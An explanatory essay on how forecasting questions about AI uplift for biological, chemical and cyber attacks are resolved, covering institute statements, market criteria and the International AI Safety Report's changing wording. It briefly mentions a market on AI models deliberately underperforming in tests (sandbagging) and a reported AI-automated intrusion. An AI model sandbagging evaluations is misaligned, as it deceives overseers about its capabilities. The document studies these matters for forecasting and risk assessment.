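# Government institutes and expert panels as judges of forecasting questions on AI uplift

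## How a question comes to rest on an authority's finding

In a forecasting question, people put a probability on a future event, and someone later settles whether it happened. Some of these questions are about whether artificial intelligence has made it easier for a person to grow a pathogen, make a chemical agent or break into a computer network. Unlike an election, these questions can't be settled by a count, so the people who write them often let an official body or a panel of experts supply the answer. Forecasters then have to judge both the technology and how that institution tends to describe it.

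### How a question resolves

Metaculus collects probabilities from thousands of forecasters and scores these forecasts once it knows the outcome. Its yes-or-no questions mostly take the form "Will X happen by date Y?" Each has resolution criteria, the written conditions under which it settles YES or NO, and only the platform's administrators may apply them. Metaculus likens the criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers disagree about what would count as YES, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own. The forecasts will also provide little information, because people were answering different questions.

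Some questions cannot be resolved as YES or NO. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when the facts remain unclear, for instance because news reports conflict, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the criteria did not cover them. In both cases, which count as annulment in the broad sense, Metaculus cancels the question and does not score its forecasts. On Manifold, a prediction market where users trade on outcomes and the price serves as a probability, the user who created a question normally resolves it. When the company considers stepping in, it weighs that user's autonomy against speed and clarity.

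Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend asking whether a clairvoyant who could see the future would be able to say definitively if events met a question's criteria, a test they credit to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. "Will AI help amateurs make biological weapons by 2028?" does poorly on this test. Even a clairvoyant who could see every laboratory and every chat log would still have to ask which amateurs the question covers, which step AI must help with, and what that help should be compared with.

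### Uplift, and why nobody observes it

Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to carry out a harmful task with AI, compared with a stated baseline such as internet access alone. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 novices, defined as people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI tools. The others could use the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with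 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Uplift on that measure is the difference between the two rates, −1.4 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Uplift is measured by comparing participants who had a chatbot with participants who did not. If one participant with a chatbot had produced the virus, that success alone would have revealed nothing about uplift, because nobody could observe how the same person would have done that summer without the chatbot. Likewise, investigators of a real attack might recover the attacker's conversations with an AI system and still not know what the attacker would have managed with a search engine.

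The answer depends on how the novice, the task and the baseline are defined. In the same month as the laboratory trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The two studies gave participants overlapping sets of models, but Zhang and colleagues set problems that people solve at a computer, and defined a novice as someone with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The results are compatible because a chatbot can help a lot with a written virology problem but only a little with handling living cells. A question worded only in terms of "uplift for novices" could refer to either kind of task.

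Other definitions of a novice would move the line again. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, studied plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks and set a minimum and a maximum level of expertise. Their biology participants had to have completed at least one college-level course in a field such as microbiology, but not a biology degree. Zhang and colleagues recruited people from English and philosophy, some of whom might well have fallen below that minimum.

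The baseline is also uncertain. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that an early and alarming classroom study of chatbots and pandemic agents had no internet-only comparison, so it could not show what the chatbots added. Researchers who include such a comparison still have to define what counts as "the internet". *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, notes that search engines now build AI into their results, which exposes the control group to some of the technology being tested.

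The institutions also disagree on what "uplift" means. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI as uplift, while the UK's government institute defines uplift studies in terms of harmful real-world tasks by bad actors. OpenAI has used the term for improvement from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison.

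Question writers have practical reasons to rely on an authority's finding. Metaculus generally rejects a question that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the question is important enough to justify the work. An administrator can check in that time whether a named body has published a given finding, but could not review the evidence on uplift. New evidence is also slow to produce. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that such experiments are hard to execute well and can take months to plan and run.

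A finished trial still needs someone to interpret it. Hong and colleagues found no significant effect on their main measure, but 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a gap just short of conventional significance. A post hoc analysis put the average benefit at about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 (harm) to 2.62. So few people finished the core sequence that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. One official could cite this paper for "no significant uplift" and another for "a modest benefit". I think both readings are defensible, so a question with money or reputation at stake needs someone whose interpretation decides the answer.

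### Three kinds of authority

Some authorities test advanced models themselves. Two of these are government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025). Their staff can see things that outsiders cannot, often because a developer has given them access.

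Other authorities review published research. The main example is the International AI Safety Report, written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. These experts run no tests of their own, so their findings can be no better than the published studies and will usually lag behind them.

A convened panel is a group of experts assembled to vote or rule on how a question resolves. Metaculus's version is the Resolution Council, an individual or group with the power to settle a particular important question. Sometimes people discover only later that they need a judge. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell cultured meat by the end of 2021. The bet proved so unclear that the parties had to find an arbiter.

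A panel answers the question as written, whereas an institute or a review publishes for its own purposes, and the resolver has to match its wording to the question's criteria. But experts on a panel vote on intuition when they lack good data. Before the laboratory trial's results were released, subject-matter experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish the core sequence. Both predictions were far too high, and the forecasters expected a large benefit from AI where the trial found none.

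### Forecasting the fact and forecasting the statement

Metaculus distinguishes questions about what an organisation says from questions that use the organisation as a proxy for the truth. "When will the World Health Organization announce the end of the pandemic?" is about the announcement itself, while "Will 2021 be the hottest year on record according to NASA?" is about the temperature and names NASA because its figures are reliable. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* presumes the second kind unless the question's author specifies otherwise, and asks for fallback sources.

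Uplift questions fall awkwardly between the two, because their writers care about the fact but can only write criteria that test for the statement. The checklist also advises against resolving a question on whether somebody says particular words, unless the words are formal or well defined, because a speaker under pressure tends to choose vague or softened ones. One of its examples of a poor question is whether a US federal body would conclude that COVID-19 came from a laboratory.

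Official language on uplift can leave room for interpretation, even when it is fairly plain by official standards. Peppin and colleagues quote a US commission on biotechnology, which concluded in January 2024 that LLMs "do not significantly increase the risk" of someone creating a bioweapon, and limited the claim to that time. This wording allows for an increase that the commission thought insignificant.

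A little probability theory separates the fact from the statement. Let p be the chance that uplift is real, in some sense that the forecaster has fixed: these novices, this task, this baseline, an effect of at least this size. Let s be the chance that the authority says so by the deadline if uplift is real, and f the chance that it says so if uplift is not real. The question can reach YES by either route, so

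P(YES) = p·s + (1 − p)·f

If a forecaster thinks uplift has probability p = 0.6, and that the authority will find it with probability s = 0.5 if it is real and f = 0.05 if it is not, then a correct finding of uplift has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and a mistaken one 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. The forecaster should therefore put the question at 0.32, or about one in three, despite thinking uplift more likely than not.

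Readers of forecasts go wrong when they infer the chance of uplift from the market price alone. Assume traders think an authority has a 5% chance of finding uplift where none exists, and the market prices a finding of uplift at 32%. If traders think the authority has a 90% chance of finding real uplift, that price implies they give uplift about a 32% chance. If they think it has only a 35% chance of finding it, the same price implies they give uplift a 90% chance. A low price can therefore reflect doubt about either the danger or the institution.

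A YES resolution is also stronger evidence than a NO. With the original numbers, a YES should raise a forecaster's probability of uplift from 0.6 to about 0.94, because false announcements are rare. A NO should lower it only to about 0.44, because a real effect would go unannounced half the time.

Much of the effort in such a forecast goes into estimating s, which depends on several conditions. The authority has to examine the matter, detect the effect, publish before the deadline, and use words that satisfy the criteria. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of these are 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, each given the ones before. Each step is likely, but the chance of all four is only about 0.52. Looser criteria raise s, but they usually raise f as well, because if "could help" is enough for YES, the question can resolve YES without the authority having found anything.

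### Reliability, consistency and exposure

This gives three tests for any authority. The first is reliability, or whether its findings are right. In the formula, a reliable authority has a high s and a low f, and the wider the gap between them, the more we can learn about uplift itself from a resolution. The gap is hard to measure when nobody observes uplift directly; the available checks are later trials and other assessors' findings on the same models. An authority that publishes nothing has made no false claim, but if the criteria treat silence as NO, the question may still resolve wrongly.

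An authority is consistent if it says the same thing on the same evidence. An observer can check this without knowing the truth, by comparing successive reports or the treatment of similar models. If the wording changes when the evidence has not, the authority's record is a poor guide to s and f. But a consistent authority can still be unreliable. For example, an institute might write "we cannot rule out uplift" about every model it examines, which is a consistent use of a hedge (wording that limits a claim). Then s and f are equal, p drops out of the formula, and the question's resolution depends only on whether the resolver accepts the hedge as a YES.

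Exposure concerns who can change or stop the statement. A minister might prefer softer or more alarming wording. A developer may have pre-publication review, which lets it see, comment on or block an evaluator's findings before release. If such a veto stopped half of the true positive findings in the worked example, s would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and P(YES) from 0.32 to 0.17, with no change in what AI can do. Pressure towards alarm would instead raise f. If f rose to 0.25, with s back at 0.5, P(YES) would be 0.40. Forecasters rarely see a veto being used, because a blocked finding looks the same from outside as one that nobody made. Under most criteria, the question resolves NO in either case.

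## A Manifold question that names four authorities

Manifold's *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation* is a yes-or-no market about "high-school educated people", with a deadline at the end of 2029. In September 2025 its price implied a 70% chance of YES. Only six people had traded on it, with Ṁ89 of Manifold's play money, so one trader could have moved the price a long way, and the price is weak evidence of what informed people expect. The user who wrote the market was also open to changing the criteria, so traders have to guess whether they will change.

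The Manifold question resolves YES if any one of five things happens. The first is an official, explicit statement by one of four sources that AI "has materially lowered barriers for non-expert individuals to create CBRN threats". The four sources are UK AISI, the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), the International AI Safety Report and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI.

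### What the statement has to contain

"Explicitly" could mean in these exact words, or in any words with the same meaning. Suppose an institute writes that novices with AI produce better plans for growing a virus than novices without it. A strict resolver would reject the sentence because it mentions neither barriers nor threats, while a generous one would accept it as describing a lowered barrier. The criteria allow both readings, so whether anything published by the Report or UK AISI is enough depends partly on who resolves the market. The tense is clearer, since "has lowered" excludes a sentence about what AI could do, or may do soon.

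The clause sets no numerical threshold for "materially" and gives no baseline. In official prose the word means roughly "enough to matter", which leaves the threshold to whoever writes the statement. That would be reasonable if the authorities used the same word, but the wording varies in writing about uplift. The market's title uses "significant", OpenAI's old definition of a High rating required "meaningfully improved assistance", and Anthropic's first safety policy used "substantially increase". A resolver would have to decide which of these are as strong as "materially".

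Statistical significance cannot replace a threshold for the size of the effect. On a related Manifold market, *By the end of June 2025, will closed-source LLMs increase access*, one commenter took the implied threshold to be a statistically significant advantage over people with only the internet. But significance depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the effect. A very large trial could find a significant improvement too small to be a concern, and the 153-person laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues could not rule out a benefit large enough to matter.

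It is also unclear which barriers count. An institute could say, based on Zhang and colleagues' results, that AI has lowered the knowledge barrier, while still doubting that many more people could make a weapon.

The clause's "non-expert" is also broader than the title's "high-school educated". A chemist with a doctorate may be a non-expert in virology. Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate degrees in science or engineering, while OpenAI's old definition of High gave an introductory undergraduate biology course as its example of basic training. A finding about either group could satisfy the clause without showing anything about high-school educated people.

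### Who speaks, and under what name

The criteria do not limit which kinds of statement from an institute count, so a formal report, a blog post, a paper its staff wrote with academics or an interview with its director could all qualify. The International AI Safety Report is a document rather than a body, so it is unclear where in the text the statement has to appear. A sentence in the summary seems likely to count, but one deep in a chapter might only be describing somebody else's study. The Frontier Model Forum's members would have a commercial interest in the statement, because they would be making it about their own products.

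A statement from one authority is enough for the market to resolve YES, even if the other three disagree. If UK AISI found that AI had lowered the barriers and CAISI found that it had not, the market would still resolve YES. The criteria also contain no provision for a retraction.

The names were already out of date in September 2025. The criteria refer to the "UK Frontier AI Safety Institute", while the background notes use the correct name, the UK AI Security Institute. The US institute had become CAISI three months earlier. I doubt a sensible resolver would reject a statement on these grounds alone. But the criteria have no rule for successors, so the decision would be harder if a government merged its institute with another office, or closed it and gave the testing to a different department.

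The question also has no start date. On a literal reading, a statement made before the market opened would count, though traders presumably assume that it would not. If a new edition of a publication repeated a sentence from an earlier one, the resolver would have to decide whether the repetition was a new statement.

A question about a different danger shows that some of these gaps are easy to close. *Will a Western frontier AI lab confirm an instance of unprompted strategic sandbagging by 2027?* concerns models that deliberately do badly in tests. It accepts confirmation from the developers, UK AISI, the "US AI Safety Institute" or two independent evaluators, METR and Apollo Research. It has a start date of 13 February 2026, defines its main terms and lists the documents that count, including blog posts and system cards (the reports that developers publish about their models). But it uses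 the US institute's old name, which had changed eight months earlier. It also allows a YES resolution based on "credible private confirmation", which other forecasters could not check.

### Four more ways to reach YES

The Manifold market's other four routes need no statement from the four authorities. Each has its own speaker, its own kind of novice and its own standard of proof:

| Route | Who has to speak | Whose ability | What they have to find |
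| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authority's statement | UK AISI, the US institute, the Frontier Model Forum or the Report | Non-expert individuals | AI has "materially lowered barriers" |
| Government study | Authors of a peer-reviewed study for or with a government agency, or a government-contracted red team (testers who play the attacker) | High-school-educated individuals | AI enhances CBRN capability, by any amount |
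| Academic study | Authors of a peer-reviewed study | Non-experts | "Extensive evidence" of uplift from at least two AI models in a prestigious venue, or a study elsewhere that others replicate within two years |
| Real attack or foiled attempt | Investigators or courts | A perpetrator with no science or engineering education after high school | AI "materially enabled" the attempt |
| Regulation | Governments | Non-expert actors | New rules or export controls cite the CBRN risk as a justification |

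A government might keep the results of a red-team exercise secret, in which case the event would have happened but nobody could resolve the market. Researchers could also replicate a 2029 study within the two years the replication rule allows and still miss the deadline. The study by Zhang and colleagues might be a candidate for the academic route if a prestigious venue published it, but the resolver would first have to accept success on computer-based problems as CBRN capability.

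The market accepts indictments and press releases, as well as court records, as evidence of a real attack. An indictment contains a prosecutor's allegations, which a court may later reject. Investigators would also have to conclude, without a baseline for comparison, that AI "materially enabled" the attempt.

The regulation route gives the weakest evidence of uplift. Legislators can act as a precaution, so a new export rule that cites the danger of amateurs making weapons could appear even if AI had helped no amateur. The chance of such a rule if uplift is real (s in the earlier formula) may therefore be hardly greater than its chance if uplift is not real (f).

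Because there are several routes to YES, it is also much more likely than any one of them. If each of the five routes has a 20% chance and they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A trader could therefore arrive close to the market's 70% while thinking each route unlikely.

The routes are not independent, because real uplift would make all of them more likely. Suppose a forecaster gives uplift a 50% chance of being real, and gives each route a 35% chance if it is and a 5% chance if it is not. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one happens falls to about 56%.

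A loose route makes YES more likely but weaker evidence of uplift. With those numbers for the other four routes and regulation left out, the chance of YES is about 50%, and a YES should raise the forecaster's probability of uplift from 50% to 82%. If regulation is added, with a 50% chance of producing a YES whether or not uplift is real, the chance of YES rises to 75%, but a YES raises the probability of uplift only to 61%. I think the market would have been better without this route.

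### A question that rests on a developer's own rating

*Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), Metaculus question 30753, depends on one company. It opened on 4 December 2024 and asked whether OpenAI would report a "pre-mitigation" score (one given before the developer adds safeguards) of High or above on CBRN by the end of 2025. At the time, OpenAI rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks. A model counted as High if it enabled an expert to develop a novel kind of threat or helped anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a CBRN threat.

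This question looks much easier to resolve than the Manifold market, because forecasters had to watch for one rating from one source on a published scale. In July 2025, nine forecasters put the chance at 40%.

But in April 2025, while the question was open, OpenAI changed the scale by replacing its framework. The new framework had a category for biological and chemical capabilities instead of CBRN. The question came from a survey with 421 respondents. In May the survey's organisers, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), announced in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they would resolve the question as Ambiguous.

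On 17 July OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company treated the launch as High in the new category as a precaution. It did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met its definition of High, which was that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

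There was then an argument for each possible resolution. OpenAI had labelled a model High because of biological and chemical risk, which favoured YES. Two points favoured NO. OpenAI had not reported a High score on CBRN, because that category no longer existed, and "treat as High" is weaker than "is High". The question's writers had also not provided for a new framework, and that kind of omission is the usual reason for annulment.

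The survey organisers' final answer was YES. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which the research group Epoch AI wrote with the organisations behind the survey, reports that answer alongside a median forecast of 30%. According to the report, a later model, GPT-5.2, met the old definition. The two accounts also differ on the starting level. Binksmith and colleagues put OpenAI's o1-preview at Low on CBRN, while Epoch AI gives the level at the time of the forecasts as Medium.

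Metaculus resolved two sister questions, *OpenAI flags medium AI cybersecurity risk by 2025* and *OpenAI flags medium AI model autonomy risk by 2025*, as YES. OpenAI's models had reached both levels before the framework changed. Metaculus appears to have left the CBRN question, listed there as *OpenAI flags high AI CBRN risk by 2025*, unresolved well past the scheduled date of 1 January 2026. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* also offered its questions on Manifold and Metaculus, so people who made the same forecast on an identically worded question could get different scores depending on where they entered it.

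Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated how much LLMs could help non-experts and, to a lesser extent, overestimated OpenAI's incentive to underreport the risk. The conclusion about incentives is useful for estimating s, because it suggests that commercial pressure does not always stop a developer from reporting risk. It is harder to establish from a rating that forecasters underestimated uplift. A precautionary High rating shows that a company would not vouch for the model's safety without extra safeguards, which can happen well before anyone measures uplift.

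Anthropic did the same. The background to Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4* explains that the company activated its ASL-3 protections, a stricter set of safeguards, because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. If a question resolves on such a decision, its outcome depends partly on how cautious the company is.

A replacement question did not remove the doubt. Metaculus' *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these biological chemical risk levels* (2025) uses the new category and asks when OpenAI will first report that a system has "achieved" each level. In November 2025 its only forecaster still predicted that OpenAI would first report High in April 2026, nine months after the ChatGPT agent launch. The forecaster may have stopped paying attention, or may not have thought that treating a model as High meant it had achieved that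 level.

### Leaving the decision to the market's creator

In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030 (Carlini 2025, *AI forecasting retrospective*). A Manifold user turned one of the questions into a market, *AI system exists that has significant CBRN risk*. In June 2025 its four traders put the probability of such a system existing by the start of 2026 at 57%, and by the start of 2030 at 87%.

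The title, which mentions CBRN, is again narrower than the question. The full text also covers sophisticated cyberattacks and other severe harm, so a model that made amateurs much better at hacking could lead to a YES resolution. The baseline is clearer than in the four-authority market, though. The model has to make a non-expert significantly better at the dangerous task, and acting like "a somewhat better search engine" is not enough.

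The creator will decide whether a model has done this using developers' reports, or independent ones if people believe the developers' reports are untrustworthy. The criteria don't specify whose belief matters. The creator could honestly accept the High label in OpenAI's announcement about ChatGPT agent as the developer's report, or reject it because OpenAI lacked definitive evidence. A trader has to predict which argument the creator would find more persuasive.

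A trader commenting on Manifold's *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production* predicted that a developer with a dangerous model would announce only something vague, and asked how the creator would handle that. The creator replied that a phrase like "extensive capacity to aid with bioweapon production" would be too vague to resolve the question YES. An announcement that rigorous experiments had shown expert-level knowledge of bioterrorism would probably be enough, and the creator considered this roughly equivalent to Anthropic's ASL-3 or OpenAI's High.

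That was a reasonable guess at the time, but Anthropic and OpenAI later applied those levels as precautions, without the conclusive evidence that the creator had expected. A trader who relied on the reply would not know whether the label or the evidence counted.

Another option is to freeze the definitions. Manifold also hosts a market on which of several high-risk thresholds AI will reach first, using the thresholds as OpenAI defined them in December 2023, so later revisions to OpenAI's framework don't change them. But OpenAI no longer rates its models against the old definitions, so someone else has to judge whether a model meets them.

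## The International AI Safety Report on biology and cyber, 2024 to 2026

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, covers general-purpose AI (AI that can do many kinds of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots). Governments asked for the series at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023.

Four texts in the International AI Safety Report series assess both biological weapons and cyberattacks. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) presented interim findings in May 2024, and *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) followed in January 2025 as the first full edition. The First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, was a shorter text on developments that could not wait for the next edition. The second edition (Bengio, Clare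 and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026. The series is a useful test of an authority's consistency because it covers the same subject as the evidence, writers and format change.

### Whose finding a sentence is

More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, under Bengio, two lead writers and several chapter leads. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A fuller draft then went to senior advisers, companies, civil society organisations and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers decided which comments to adopt.

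Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also reviewed the 2026 draft. They could comment on findings about their own products but could not block them.

A secretariat provides operational support. For the 2026 edition, it had nine people at UK AISI and five at Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The UK government commissioned that edition, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), and the Crown owns the copyright. The Manifold market treats the Report and UK AISI as separate authorities, but they share staff and a sponsor. Some evidence supports treating them as separate. The contributor lists name nobody from UK AISI as a writer, and Bengio wrote in the first edition that the government had agreed to the scientists' complete independence, though outsiders cannot check for private pressure.

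All four texts carry a disclaimer and give the chair ultimate responsibility. In 2024 and 2025, the disclaimer stated that the text did not represent the views of the chair, of any individual writer or adviser, or of the supporting governments. The 2026 version states only that it "does not necessarily represent" those views.

Taken literally, the older disclaimer means that nobody holds the Report's findings. It makes more sense to attribute them to the writing team as a group, which had full discretion over the content, with Bengio accountable for them, than to the countries that nominated panel members. A question about what the British government believes should therefore not resolve based on the Report, and a headline saying that 30 countries had found uplift would be wrong.

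Some sentences in the reports do not come from the writing team. The 2026 edition opens with forewords by a British and an Indian minister. In the first edition, Bengio added a note after the writing period ended on 5 December 2024, warning that OpenAI had since announced much stronger results from a model called o3. The writers also report other people's opinions. In the 2026 edition, they write that "some experts" argue that general-purpose AI makes biological or chemical weapons "somewhat easier" to develop than internet access alone does. A resolver might be tempted to use that sentence because it includes a baseline, which Manifold's clause lacks, but the writers did not adopt the claim as their own.

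Interviews with the Report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, are not part of the Report, though it is similarly tempting to treat them as if they were. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), published for the launch of the 2026 edition, he describes a number of concerns as "only theoretical until this year".

### Four statements on biology

The main claim about biology changed in every text:

| Text | Claim | Hedge | Evidence cited |
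| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interim report, May 2024 | AI presents no "clear current threat" | Future threats are hard to assess or rule out | A few studies of access to information, with mixed results; none on practical laboratory work |
| First edition, January 2025 | AI is "lowering some barriers" to chemical and biological weapons for novices and experts | "Some"; practical use to novices is uncertain | OpenAI's tests of its o1 model; studies of attack planning; protein-design models |
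| First Key Update, October 2025 | AI "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons" | "Could soon"; the evidence is limited and contested | A test of virology troubleshooting; protein design; developers' precautionary safeguards |
| Second edition, February 2026 | AI "can lower existing expertise barriers" | "Can"; substantial uncertainty about overall risk | The virology test; a company trial with an internet-only group; earlier studies that found little or no effect |

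New evidence accounts for much of the change between May 2024 and January 2025. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. Bengio recounts that evaluators in the company's tests rated o1's plans for producing biological threats above plans by experts with doctorates 72% of the time. They preferred its laboratory instructions to the experts' instructions 80% of the time, up from 55% for GPT-4. OpenAI raised its rating of the biological risk from low to medium.

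But these results support the phrase "for both novices and experts" only for experts, and Manifold's clause is about novices. OpenAI had not tested how useful o1 was to novices, whom the first edition describes as typically having a bachelor's degree or less in a relevant subject. The evidence for novices came from tests in which they planned faster with chatbots than with the internet alone. Other studies had found no significant improvement in the plans themselves, and nobody had yet published a trial of novices doing laboratory work with a chatbot's help.

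The scope had changed too. The interim report left out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons because there was too little scientific work to assess. The first edition added chemical weapons. It also classed broad scientific models as general-purpose AI, including AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. The interim report had treated tools for redesigning proteins as narrow AI. Some of the barriers that the first edition described AI as "lowering" in January 2025 were barriers for scientists who use such tools, and the interim report's claim eight months earlier had not covered them.

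Between January and October 2025 the wording weakened from "lowering some barriers" to "could soon assist", even though the evidence had become stronger. The Key Update cites a study in which language models beat 94% of the experts tested at troubleshooting virology protocols. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also added safeguards to new models as a precaution. Neither development suggests that AI had become less useful to an attacker.

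Both sentences can be true, because AI could lower some barriers without helping anybody develop a complete weapon. But the document does not mention that it has moved to a harder standard, and its summary box states that AI capabilities "are uplifting both biological and cyber threats". Someone who read only the box would get a different answer from someone who also read the section.

A change of writers may explain part of the difference. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl had become the lead writers, and only five of the 28 people in January's writing group were among the 16 in October's. However, the previous lead writer and the previous scientific lead stayed in the group. The contributor lists do not show who drafted which section, so nobody can trace "could soon" to a particular newcomer.

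The wording changed from "could soon" in the October 2025 Key Update to "can" in the February 2026 edition, though the lead writers stayed the same. The 2026 edition gives more space to a trial that compared people using AI models without safeguards with people who had only the internet. The models provided substantial help with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. But the trial appears to come from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Opus 4, which was already among the Key Update's sources. If so, the change in wording reflects style, or a second reading of old results, more than new data.

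The 2026 International AI Safety Report calls the evidence of real-world uplift "mixed". Earlier trials had found little or no effect, but they used small and possibly unrepresentative groups and models that have since been surpassed. The report includes only evidence published before December 2025, so it could not include the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. It also narrows its scope to "emerging risks", dropping subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright, but this probably made little difference here because it still covers biological risk.

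In both full editions, the studies behind the strongest claims about biology came from developers. OpenAI tested o1, and Anthropic apparently ran the trial with an internet-only group. Independent researchers have trouble running similar studies. Bengio and colleagues explain that a realistic study of weapon-making could break national security laws or international treaties, so researchers use harmless stand-ins such as growing low-risk bacteria. Governments also classify much of the relevant data. Commercial pressure can therefore affect the Report even if no one changes its text, because developers choose what to test and how much of the result to publish.

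The precautionary safeguards show only that a company was unsure whether its models help novices. If a forecasting question accepts either a developer's rating or the Report as its authority, both may reflect that same company's uncertainty.

### Applying the Manifold clause

Manifold's clause requires a statement that AI "has materially lowered barriers for non-expert individuals to create CBRN threats". The interim report does not meet this requirement on any reading.

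The first edition comes closest to supporting a YES. Its sentence mentions barriers and novices, describes something already under way, and covers two of the four CBRN categories. But it doesn't meet the "materially" condition, because "some" refers to how many barriers are falling, not how far. A resolver could settle the market YES on this sentence only by reading the condition generously.

The Key Update changes the answer back to NO, at least for a resolver who relies on the biology section, because "could soon" describes a future possibility. A generous resolver could find more support for YES in the summary box, but it mentions neither barriers nor non-experts.

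The 2026 edition again implies that AI could help novices, since it says that AI can lower the barrier of expertise and allow "more actors to cause harm". But it doesn't say that this has happened or estimate the size of the effect. It is also more cautious about novices than the first edition, because it describes a continuing debate over whether AI mainly helps people who already have expertise or enables people who have little.

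The claim about barriers is also less prominent in the 2026 edition. In the first edition, "lowering some barriers" appeared in the key information box at the top of the biology section. In 2026, "can lower existing expertise barriers" appears in the body of the section. The executive summary's paragraph on biology contains only the weaker claim that AI can provide information about weapons development, including expert-level laboratory instructions.

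A strict resolver would answer NO for all four publications. A generous one would answer NO for the interim report, YES for the first edition, probably NO for the Key Update and probably YES for the second edition. No evidence from those 21 months suggested that AI was becoming less helpful to attackers.

This makes s, the chance that the authority announces uplift if it is real, hard to estimate from the Report's record. A forecaster who read "lowering some barriers" in January 2025 might reasonably have expected "has lowered" in the next text. Suppose that, if uplift is real, the next edition has a 60% chance of containing a sentence as strong as January's, and the resolver has a 50% chance of accepting it. Then s for that edition is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, however good the evidence is. The January sentence probably does not count, because the market seems to have opened after the first edition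 came out. The market's background notes use the name that UK AISI took in February 2025.

### Cyberattacks

On cyberattacks the claims are firmer, and the evidence for them changed more:

| Text | Claim | Hedge | Evidence cited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interim report, May 2024 | AI reduces the expertise that attacks require | No substantial evidence that it can automate sophisticated tasks | Research demonstrations, such as hacking a highly insecure website |
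| First edition, January 2025 | Attackers are beginning to use AI, which lowers technical barriers | Risks are "currently limited"; expert knowledge is still essential | Tests and competitions; reports of use by state-sponsored groups |
| First Key Update, October 2025 | AI is "uplifting" cyber threats | Systems are weak at carrying out full attacks without human guidance | A forecast by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre; a competition; reports from AI companies and Europol |
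| Second edition, February 2026 | Strong evidence shows that criminal and state-sponsored attackers use AI | The effect on the overall scale and severity of attacks is uncertain | Companies' reports of misuse; AI tools on underground markets; a competition |

The interim report had evidence only from simple exercises and narrow tasks. By January 2025, o1 had detected 79% of the vulnerabilities (exploitable software flaws) in tests based on a US government competition, against 21% for an OpenAI model released four months earlier. Without guidance, though, models still could not solve hacking exercises that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. In November 2025 a developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of a real intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions.

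Bengio and colleagues therefore treat attackers' use of AI as established, but not its effect. Attacks may look more frequent because AI assists them or because defenders have become better at detecting them, and incident reports are rarely enough to separate the two. A table in their cyber section uses probability words to grade AI's role in several kinds of attack. They also leave open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, so an unskilled attacker could gain uplift even as networks became safer overall.

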